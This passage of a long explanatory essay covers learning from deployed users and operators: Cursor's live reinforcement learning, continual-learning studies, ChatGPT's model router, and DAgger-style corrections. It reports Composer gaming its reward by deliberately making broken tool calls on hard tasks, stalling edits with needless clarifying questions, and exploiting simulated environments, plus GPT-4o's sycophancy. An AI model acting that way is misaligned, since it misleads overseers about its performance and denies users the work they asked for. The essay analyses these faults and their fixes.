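The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming that people typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers mainly got fewer unwanted interruptions.

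The other benefit is that the model learns from real users. Developers train coding agents mostly on simulated tasks, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor makes those tasks resemble sessions in its editor, with the same tools. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The simulated computer is also imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and then tries to game the reward. Training on live sessions removes the mismatch because the model learns in the setting where people use it.

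### Cursor's loop and its costs

Cursor has since applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. (Elon Musk's SpaceXAI later acquired the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).) Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. Its data pipeline turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
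4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

Jackson and colleagues say that, even with that much data in each five-hour round, the training signal is noisy and progress requires large batches.

Part of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure to Cursor, says that in a simulation a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 10% of the time on a hard one. The developer can subtract the average from each result, so a success counts for 0.1 on the easy task and 0.9 on the hard one. A live user sees only one attempt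 at each task, so unless the developer has some other estimate of the difficulty, the model gets as much credit for succeeding at an easy task as at a hard one.

Keeping the data on-policy also wastes computing power, because the training machines can't start the next update until enough people have used the current version. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that this leaves Cursor's processors idle for long periods. In simulated training, the model can keep producing attempts while the weights change, although this makes the data slightly stale.

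Live training can't produce a good model from nothing, because people won't use a bad model enough to provide the feedback it needs. A failed attempt in simulation also uses only computing time, without wasting a customer's time. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first, and Dzhulgakov describes the live stage as the cherry on top.

The short cycle also limits what Cursor can check. A company that releases a version every five hours puts out about 34 a week. Even if only 1% of releases contained a serious fault that its tests had missed, there would be a 29% chance of at least one in any given week. Small losses can also add up. If a test suite compares each version with the one before and raises an alarm when the score drops by one point, a series of updates that each lower the score by 0.2 points will lower it by almost seven points in a week without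 raising an alarm. A developer can catch this drift by also comparing each version with a fixed one from months ago.

### What the A/B test showed

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users who let the editor choose their model. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Given Cursor's traffic, the changes are probably not due to chance, but it is less clear how much the agent's work improved.

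The first measure overlaps with the training signal, since part of the reward came from the edits. It can also improve when the agent does less. Suppose that Composer makes 100 edits, 80 of them safe and 20 risky, and that users keep 90% of the safe ones and half of the risky ones, or 82 in total. If Composer declines to make ten of the risky edits, users keep 77 out of 90. The share kept rises from 82% to 85.6%, a bigger improvement than Cursor's, although users keep five fewer edits. Latency may also fall when the agent attempts less, because it can answer sooner.

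Dissatisfied messages fell, which counts against this explanation, since users who asked for an edit and didn't get one would presumably complain. But Composer did learn to avoid edits at one point during live training, and Cursor would need to report how often each version made edits to rule this explanation out.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

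The model probably learned to make broken calls on hard tasks because training made every other response less likely. Honest attempts usually failed and got a negative reward, which shifted probability to other responses. Training never discouraged broken calls, because those examples were discarded and had no effect on the weights. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

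In the second, subtler case, Composer received a penalty for bad edits but not for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of those questions are useful, because requests can be ambiguous. But the reward function kept encouraging them however rarely the model edited, and without a change the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

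Tab's simplified reward helps explain the fault. Silence gets a reward of 0 there, which is appropriate because nobody asked for a suggestion. If an agent asked to edit a file had the same rewards, with 0 for asking a question, it would ask one whenever its chance of success, p, was below 25%. With a penalty of 0.1 for each question, it would edit whenever p − 0.25 was greater than −0.1, so the threshold would fall to 15%. Cursor hasn't published its new formula. A flat penalty like this one would also discourage questions that users need, so it would be better to wait for the user's answer and judge the question by the edit that followed.

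### Whether live users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model is optimising against the whole production system and can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that raises it is by definition better.

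That last claim is true but doesn't help, because nobody could hack such a reward. The argument is interesting only when the reward is flawed, and then it needs three premises:

1. The hack makes the product worse for the user.
2. The user notices.
3. Her reaction reaches the reward and lowers it.

The broken tool calls probably satisfied the first premise, and often the second, since a user can see that her task has failed. They didn't satisfy the third, because the pipeline discarded exactly the examples in which users had reason to be annoyed.

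A single needless clarifying question looks reasonable to a user, who has no way of knowing that last week's version of the model would have made the edit without asking. If the user simply answers, that response doesn't lower the model's reward. The problem is visible only across thousands of sessions, as a fall in the editing rate. Cursor caught this reward hack because someone there was tracking how often the model edited.

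Jackson and colleagues could fairly reply that bug reports don't have to pass through the reward, and that monitoring live use also lets engineers learn from users' experience. But monitoring doesn't need live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that during simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times using only the terminal. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate tricks in simulated tasks where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, which monitoring tools also caught, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code.

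Live users are most useful for exposing faults that harm them quickly and visibly, such as a model that keeps misreading what they want, which a simulation may be unable to detect. They are much less useful for exposing a security hole that nobody finds until a year later. A developer who relies on live users also has to accept that they will use the faulty version before it is fixed.

### When the reaction comes hours later

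Composer's users usually react to a suggested edit within an hour, which suits a five-hour training cycle. Agents increasingly work in the background on longer tasks, and a user may come back only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

It will be hard to keep such feedback on-policy as tasks get longer. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the version that did the work is out of date before the user sees the result. Cursor could train only on reactions that arrive in time, but then the model would learn mostly from short tasks. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was still shortening the interval between releases to stabilise training, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

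A late reaction is also hard to connect with a cause. Reinforcement learning has to divide credit or blame for the result among the agent's many steps. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. An agent's work on one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If it calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

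For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. The method is close to the self-distillation described earlier, except that a hint about one step replaces the user's reply. When the model makes a bad tool call, for example, the developers insert a reminder of the available tools just before the call, and training changes the model's predictions for that step only. This works for mistakes that someone can locate. If a user returns after eight hours and says the whole approach was wrong, a developer still has to find the step where it went wrong before writing the hint.

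### Reusing old data and losing old skills

A model that keeps learning may lose what it knew before. Researchers call a substantial loss catastrophic forgetting. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, seems to reduce it. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that models trained this way forgot less, and that the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that learns from its own attempts can only strengthen or weaken things it already does, so its predictions tend to move less.

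The rule is only approximate. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, but the correlation between distance and forgetting across its models and tasks was 0.52. That accounts for about a quarter of the variation (0.52² = 0.27), so a developer has to test the old skills rather than assume from the distance that they are safe.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested live updates with only one attempt at each scenario. A model with 8 billion weights had to keep following complex rules while another model, which adapted as the first one improved, tried to talk it into breaking them. An automatic checker supplied the reward. The 100 scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested the model on every group after each stage. Before any training, it followed the rules 27.2% of the time.

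| Method | Success on groups still to come | Points lost on earlier groups | Final success, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in the prompt, no training | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods that, unlike SDPO, use only the score. All three beat the version that kept past examples in its prompt. The first column is the fairest comparison, since by the end the trained models had practised on all 100 scenarios. The second column measures forgetting only within this task, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic or French.

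Fallah and colleagues also tested how fresh the data has to be. They stored each attempt and let training reuse it for a limited number of updates. With REINFORCE++, success improved as they raised the limit from 1 to 25, but training became unstable at 50. Training with SDPO stayed stable at 50. Cursor's insistence on fully fresh data may therefore be stricter than necessary, although a limit that works with 100 scenarios and a small model may not work for Composer.

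### What happens after weeks of updates

Most of these experiments are short. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads the user's next message, votes on whether the previous answer was good, and extracts a hint if the message contains a correction. The assistant keeps serving requests while another part of the system trains it. In simulations, the assistant matched its users' preferences after about ten sessions. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updated an agent every night and found that the agent kept its gains from day to day, but the test had one simulated user and lasted four days.

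Sirisilp Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* follows models for much longer. A small model (Qwen3, with 0.6 billion weights) attempts 30 tasks a day. Each night a judge picks the attempts worth learning from, and training adjusts a small set of added weights on those and on recent earlier lessons. Kongsilp calls each run a life and ran 127 of them, some lasting a simulated year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy what a customer describes. The model started at about 13 points out of 100. Here are the average scores in the first experiment, according to who chose the lessons:

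| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

For a week, a model that judged its own work learned almost as well as one trained on true outcomes, but it then lost most of the gain. In a separate set of year-long runs with the third kind of judge, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The decline occurred with all four designs tested for the added weights, and it began too late for a four-day test to detect.

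Kongsilp then replaced self-judgment with a separate, fixed model that reads only the user's request and reaction. This judge can't get worse along with the learner, but it can still misread polite thanks, as described earlier. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score. Of 20 lives that used such a judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 points or below. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or above, and the exception never accepted any lessons.

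Across 97 lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges, and it was weak among the self-judging lives alone. The first-night comparison is better evidence because all the models were about equally good at that point.

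### When the lessons are wrong, and when they are too few

The WebShop customers knew whether the purchase was right. In a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the agent changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database that the customer can't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent even after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the lessons that the judge accepted for its nightly training.

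A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 23% to 4% on the test tasks after 30 days of learning from customers' thanks. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model scored 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers. Training on true outcomes may have lowered the overall score because the lessons were unbalanced. About three quarters of the successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other two kinds. Customers' thanks did no extra harm to the 0.6-billion model, probably because it accepted only about two lessons a day.

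Keeping failures out of the lessons wasn't enough either. Kongsilp's most cautious judge accepted a lesson only after a clear verdict. Four of its five WebShop lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. These lives learned from about 2 attempts a day, compared with about 20 for lives that used the true outcome.

Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fade open but doubts that scarcity alone explains it, because earlier lives with even fewer lessons kept their gains. But those lives stopped on day 14, when the later ones hadn't faded yet. Repetition is another possible cause. Each night's training replayed the most recent 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson was replayed for more than 20 nights at 2 new lessons a day, compared with two or three nights at 20 a day. The model may have trained too much on a handful of purchases. Kongsilp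 suggests running a life with 2 true successes a day, which would show whether small numbers are enough to cause the fade. Varying the replay would test whether repetition causes it.

These findings depend on simulated users and very small models. Kongsilp wrote the rules for how the WebShop customers behave, including how often they are polite about failure, and real customers may be blunter. The skill that the model learned and later lost was also narrow, consisting almost entirely of completing a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps. A larger model might judge its own work better. The lives that used the true outcome also differed from those that used other judges, because the model got no second try after a failure.

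Scale should help with some of these problems. A single misread goodbye can make up most of one night's training for Kongsilp's model. Composer 2 starts from a model with about a trillion weights, and Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, so one misread reaction hardly matters. But averaging over many reactions doesn't remove errors that most of them share. If customers usually thank an agent for a certain kind of failure, training on a million of those reactions will reinforce the failure more reliably than training on ten. Programmers can at least run the code that Composer gives them, so their position is closer to that of the WebShop customers than to that of the airline's customers.

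### Learning from text without scores

Kongsilp's judges reduce each attempt to a yes, a no or a blank, which throws away most of what the reaction contained. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft project, keep the text and do without scores. Each round works as follows:

1. The model in service attempts tasks, and the developer collects the record of its actions and the text that came back.
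2. The model reads these records one after another and writes down general lessons, adding to those it already has.
3. A frozen copy of the model gets the lessons in its prompt. The model in training, which doesn't see them, writes a response to a recorded situation, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the copy's.
4. The developer puts the trained model into service, and it collects new records.

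As in SDPO, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged here over the tokens *t* of the response:

loss = average over t of KL( π(· | situation, response so far) ‖ π_frozen(· | lessons, situation, response so far) )

The prompt contains lessons from many attempts rather than one user's reply, so training can teach a general rule and not just a correction to one answer.

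The researchers tested the method on two small text games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the model has to cross a nine-square grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. A model with 1.7 billion weights solved 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt, and 31.1% after training on them. Training on a larger model's lessons raised its score only to 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies that the small model couldn't carry out. In Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights went from 7.5% to 21.4% after training on written lessons, but only to 7.8% after training on the raw records.

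The method also caused little forgetting. The model in training writes its own responses, so the data is on-policy, and its score on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to where it began. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate responses written by the copy with the lessons, that score fell steadily.

The method is called reward-free because it needs no numerical reward, but it still needs text that reports what happened. The game's messages state whether a move was legal, hit a wall, ended in a hole or reached the goal, and they are always accurate and contain no pleasantries. The procedure doesn't check the model's lessons against any other source. If the text came from τ²-bench's airline customers instead, the model might turn whatever they thanked it for into a general rule.

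## Changing the parts around the model

If a support bot answers from an outdated document, training the model on users' complaints may not help, because the fault is outside the model's weights. The developer may instead need to change the architecture, which is the arrangement of models, routers, memory, tools, filters and prompts that produces an answer.

Engineers also use "architecture" for the internal design of a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. User feedback seldom changes that design directly. A thumbs-down doesn't show which layer to change, and changing one usually means training a new model. Complaints about slowness may lead a developer to look for a faster design, but she will choose it by experiment.

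### Finding the part at fault

A complaint concerns the whole answer, while the fault may lie in one part. Suppose a shop's bot tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a laptop, when the limit is 14. The bot consists of a router that picks an expert, a search that retrieves a page from that expert's documents, and a model that writes the answer. At least three faults could produce the same sentence:

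- The router picked the expert on general returns, whose documents give 30 days for most goods.
- The router picked the right expert, but the search retrieved last year's policy, when laptops also had 30 days.
- The search retrieved the right page, which gives 14 days for computers and 30 for accessories, and the model copied the wrong number.

The developer can find the fault by replaying the request and correcting one part at a time, in the order the parts run. She starts by forcing the router to pick the right expert. If the bot now answers 14 days, the router was at fault. If it still answers 30, she also gives the model the right page. If that doesn't help, the fault is probably in the model or its prompt, and she can swap in another model to check. If she had started with the page, the answer would have been right whether the router or the search had failed, and she couldn't have told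 which.

To decide what to fix first, she needs more than one request. Say she replays 100 answers that users complained about and that staff have confirmed to be wrong:

| What she corrects | Answers still wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 |
| The expert | 74 |
| The expert and the page | 31 |
| The expert, the page and the model | 12 |

Eight answers came out right when she reran the questions without changing anything, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Without that rerun, she would have blamed the router for 26 errors instead of 18. The search accounts for 43 and the model for 19. The last 12 may have other causes, such as policy pages that contradict each other. In this invented case, she should start with the search, even if a new model would be easier to install.

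Some wrong answers have two causes. If the search finds an outdated page and the model also misreads tables, correcting only one of them leaves the answer wrong, so a developer who tests only single corrections will conclude that neither is at fault. The table counts such an answer as the model's error because that was the last correction she made. Other errors can be fixed in either of two places. For example, a better search might find the current page, or a stronger model might notice that the page is a year old and look for a newer one. It then makes little sense to ask which part was to blame, and the developer may as well choose the easier repair.

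### Why one change alters the other parts

The developer should also replay requests that nobody complained about, because a repair can break answers that used to be right. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls the underlying problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model that combines many input signals, for example, if the values of one signal shift, retraining may change the weights of all the others, so nobody can improve one input in isolation.

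They also describe a team training a second model to correct the first one's errors. The second model comes to depend on those errors, so improving the first model can make the combined result worse.

A router depends on the models behind it in a similar way. Suppose a fast model gets 60% of hard questions right and a slow one gets 85%, so the router has learned to send hard questions to the slow model. The developer then raises the fast model's accuracy on those questions to 83%. The router still sends them to the slow model, and users wait longer for a gain of only two percentage points. Retraining the router on old logs could preserve the mistake, because every user who switched to the slow model in those logs was reacting to the fast model before it improved.

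ChatGPT had been sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3, 2025, and found that it now handled these messages just as well. OpenAI therefore started sending them to Instant so that people in distress would get help sooner.

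Parts can also affect each other through ordinary software mistakes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update also unintentionally shortened the Extended setting, which people choose because they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored it 25 days later.

The result of a swap test holds only for the versions of the other parts used in the test, because of entanglement. After repairing the search, the developer should rerun the test before deciding that the model is the next thing to fix.

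### The launch of GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

The best-known dispute over a part outside the model concerns ChatGPT's router. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

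Measured correctness was a useful addition because it doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer. The switching signal presumably came mostly from paying users, since only they had the menu for choosing a model at launch, even though the router also chose models for everyone else.

On the same day, GPT-5 replaced five older models, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint among the user reactions Willison read on Reddit the next day. The Decoder reports that other people found the router opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI was using it to send costly requests to cheaper models. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, according to Fortune (2025).

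OpenAI responded within days. Its release notes show that by August 12 the company had restored GPT-4o for all paying users, allowed Plus subscribers to send the reasoning model 3,000 messages a week, and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. On August 15 it made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved and professional.

Some complaints about GPT-5's manner may have been reactions to OpenAI's deliberate effort to make it less sycophantic. On the launch page, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave fewer than half as many sycophantic replies as before on a targeted test, and warned that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. After the update that made GPT-5 warmer, the company found no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

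Because four changes came in just over a week, outsiders can't tell which one satisfied which users. The demand for GPT-4o also shows little about the router, since people who missed GPT-4o's manner would have missed it even if the router had picked the right version of GPT-5 every time. The demand doesn't show that GPT-4o's answers were better, either, because an update in April had made that model flatter users.

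OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. By June, OpenAI had stated in its release notes that models would generally stay available for 90 days after a successor came out. The complaints of August 2025 seem to have had a more lasting effect on how OpenAI withdraws models than on which ones it keeps.

### How automatic routing ended

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. In the release note, OpenAI gave the reason as "To maximize choice". That is an odd description, because these users could already choose reasoning, as the word "still" in the note implies, and they lost the option of letting ChatGPT decide. Subscribers to more expensive plans, such as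 Plus and Pro, kept that option.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays two further explanations for the rollback from WIRED. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat. WIRED's unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Both could be true, since a user who leaves because an answer takes too long is giving implicit feedback.

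The circumstances make the source's account plausible. Platformer reports that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. In October, Nick Turley, who runs the product, told staff that the company aimed to have 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The source could be right even though OpenAI has written that its daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching record highs, because a feature can slow a service's growth without stopping it. If cost was the motive, as Gizmodo supposes, the change also saved money.

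If OpenAI measured the fall with an A/B test, with and without the router, that would be good evidence that the router caused it. A comparison of daily use before and after August 7 would be much weaker evidence, because GPT-4o disappeared on the same day.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu in March 2026 and ended it for both plans on September 14, according to the company's later release notes, which don't include a reason. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer makes it switch to a higher level on these plans, according to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

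By December 2026, most paying users choose how much the model thinks. OpenAI lists a single model, GPT-6 Sol, for every level from Instant to Extra High, with GPT-6.2 taking over as it becomes available. The company has largely carried out its 2025 plan to merge the fast and reasoning models, but users now make the choice the router used to make. Free and Go users get a smaller model and a Think button for harder questions. Some switching is still automatic, since a ChatGPT Business setting lets Instant think longer when needed, and ChatGPT can switch for safety reasons on Plus and Pro.

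### Whether the simpler design is better

There is good evidence that many users dislike waiting. In September 2025, after some users said the reasoning model took too long, OpenAI added a control for thinking time and gave Plus subscribers a faster default. It made the January 2026 cut for the same reason. But the router gave up speed to gain accuracy, and users' preference for speed doesn't show how much they valued the accuracy.

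The router gave far more people answers from a reasoning model. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, the share of free users who used reasoning rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. This is evidence against the suspicion that the router mainly moved people to cheaper models, though the figures measure users, not requests. If free users went back to their old habits in December, about six in every hundred stopped getting answers from a reasoning model.

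Daily use is a poor measure of that loss. Suppose the router sends questions from 100 users to a reasoning model that takes 30 seconds longer than the fast model but gets 90 right instead of 80. All 100 users wait longer, but the 10 who gain a right answer don't know it, because they never see the wrong answer the fast model would have given. If the developer removes the router, all 100 get a faster reply. Perhaps 4 of the 10 who now get a wrong answer notice the error, and the other 6 have every reason to think the service has improved.

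The router might still not have been worth the wait. In this example, users wait 50 minutes in total to avoid ten errors, or five minutes per error. That is too long to wait to avoid getting a football score wrong, but very little to avoid getting the dose of a medicine wrong.

This is the best reason for deferring to users. The user spends her own time and usually knows how much depends on the answer, while a router has to infer this from her words. A more accurate answer also doesn't help a user who closes the window before it arrives. Fast models have improved too. In an internal OpenAI test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, which became the free default in August 2026, gave about 62% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. So a free user probably loses less without a router than she did in 2025.

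But to choose well, she also needs to know how likely the fast model is to be wrong about her question, and a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one. Using the router may not have taught her this. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT didn't always show when Instant had passed a request to Thinking if the reasoning was brief. She could easily notice the long waits without knowing how many of her good answers came from the reasoning model. Free users may also have made little use of reasoning before the router because they didn't know what the option was for. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a faster answer is often a worse one.

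On the day OpenAI ended routing for Plus and Pro, it also changed a default for its Health feature. New connections to the feature would let ChatGPT use a person's health data without asking each time, because more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. Those users had picked between options that the settings described, even if they didn't foresee every consequence. By contrast, users who came back less often because of the router had never compared the two answers it was choosing between.

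The user knows how serious an error would be for her, and the developer can measure how often each model makes one. The system could therefore tell her that the fast model often gets questions like hers wrong and ask whether she wants to wait for the slower one. That would add a step to many conversations, so the developer would have to reserve it for cases where the slower model is much more accurate.

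OpenAI doesn't always defer to users. It has stopped switching models automatically for difficult questions but still does so for safety. When it began switching models in sensitive and emotional conversations in September 2025, Turley said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system would switch message by message. The difference is defensible, because someone in acute distress may be unable to judge which model she needs, but the same argument applies, more weakly, to a user who can't tell that a legal question is hard.

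OpenAI could measure what free users lost by having Instant answer recorded questions that the router had sent to the reasoning model, then asking experts to grade both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The December release note doesn't include such a comparison. Without one, the episode shows only that free users came back less often, if WIRED's source is right, when that particular router chose between those two models at their 2025 speeds. A router that added three seconds instead of thirty might have had a different effect. OpenAI cut its reasoning model's default thinking time again a month after it removed the router for free users.

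## Corrections from the people who operate the system

People who run or supervise a system for a living are often better placed to judge it than ordinary users are. A nurse who dismisses an alarm will probably see the patient again within the hour, and a safety driver who takes the wheel has been watching the road. A ChatGPT user rarely finds out that the slower model would have given her a better answer.

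Operators' feedback mostly comes from the work itself. They can override a decision, as when a moderator restores a post that a filter removed, take over a machine while it is moving, escalate a case to someone more senior, or write an incident report. Unlike most consumers, they are trained and are responsible for the result. They may also learn the outcome, though the delay varies a lot. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use and found that outcomes in acute care were usually known within hours or days, while those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks.

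But operators are also busy, and they form habits. After dismissing thirty false alarms in a morning, they may dismiss the next one without reading it. They may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

### Why copying an expert is not enough

An operator's correction can be more useful than a thumbs-down because it often shows what the system should have done. The obvious way to use this knowledge is imitation learning, in which a developer records an expert at work and trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. But experts seldom get into the situations where a beginner needs help.

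Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple model to steer in a kart-racing game by copying a person's laps on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps didn't make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar territory, and that after one mistake it is lost for the rest of the run. By step *t* the chance that it has gone wrong is about *t*ε, so over *T* steps the expected number of wrong steps is about

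ε + 2ε + … + Tε ≈ T²ε / 2

If a model trained by plain imitation has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one, it will take about 5 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task. If it recovered at once, it would average 0.1. Ross and colleagues give T²ε as the general upper limit on the extra loss from plain imitation, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate.

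Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
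5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the model trained by plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, in this case a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its runs never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger collected examples of getting unstuck as soon as its model got stuck.

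Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, at least one of the models satisfies

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single model on the situations collected over *N* rounds, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, *u* is small and the extra cost grows with *T* instead of *T*². When the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as a robot dropping a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

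Unlike Cursor's method, DAgger can keep data from earlier versions of the model. The expert supplies the right action, such as how to steer back from the edge of the road, and that action doesn't depend on which version of the model drove there.

### Takeovers by robot operators

In the kart game, the expert had to supply the right steering for every moment of a lap while the model drove. Doing this with a real robot would be tedious and sometimes dangerous, so developers often use takeovers instead. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), a person watches a robot fold clothes, takes full control when it gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor position, and guides it back to a point from which it can continue. The developers train the final model on the combined data from all the rounds.

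*Pixel-UMI* (2026) starts from demonstrations by people wearing sensors, but these don't fully specify the commands a robot needs when it touches things. An operator therefore uses virtual-reality controllers to adjust the robot's movements while it works, which is easier than steering it through the whole task. After each round, the developers train a new model from scratch on the demonstrations, the earlier robot data and the complete new runs, including the robot's own actions.

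Training a model on actions the operator didn't correct partly treats her inaction as approval. That is reasonable if she was watching closely and would have stepped in to correct a mistake. If she was looking at her phone, the model learns to repeat the mistakes she missed.

A few corrections can greatly improve a system's performance. *FlowDAgger* (2026) tested eight tasks on real robots, with 5 to 20 corrected runs per task, and left the underlying model unchanged. Success at packing a toolbox rose from 13% to 80% after ten corrections, while success at inserting a plug rose only from 60% to 72% after twenty. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the improvement with the plug could be luck, but the one with the toolbox almost certainly isn't. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 63% on the toolbox, or five fewer successes, a difference too small to show that the new method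 is better on that task.

In *RoboPrompt* (2026), success on three tasks rose with successive rounds of DAgger, while the amount of human steering fell or stayed about the same. Operators can intervene less because a robot has improved or because they have come to trust it, so the number of interventions alone is an ambiguous measure of progress. Here, the success rates support the first explanation.

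### How treatment hides a correct warning

An intervention can also prevent people from learning what the system would have done without it. When a safety driver brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself. In a hospital, the same problem can affect all the records a developer uses to retrain a model.

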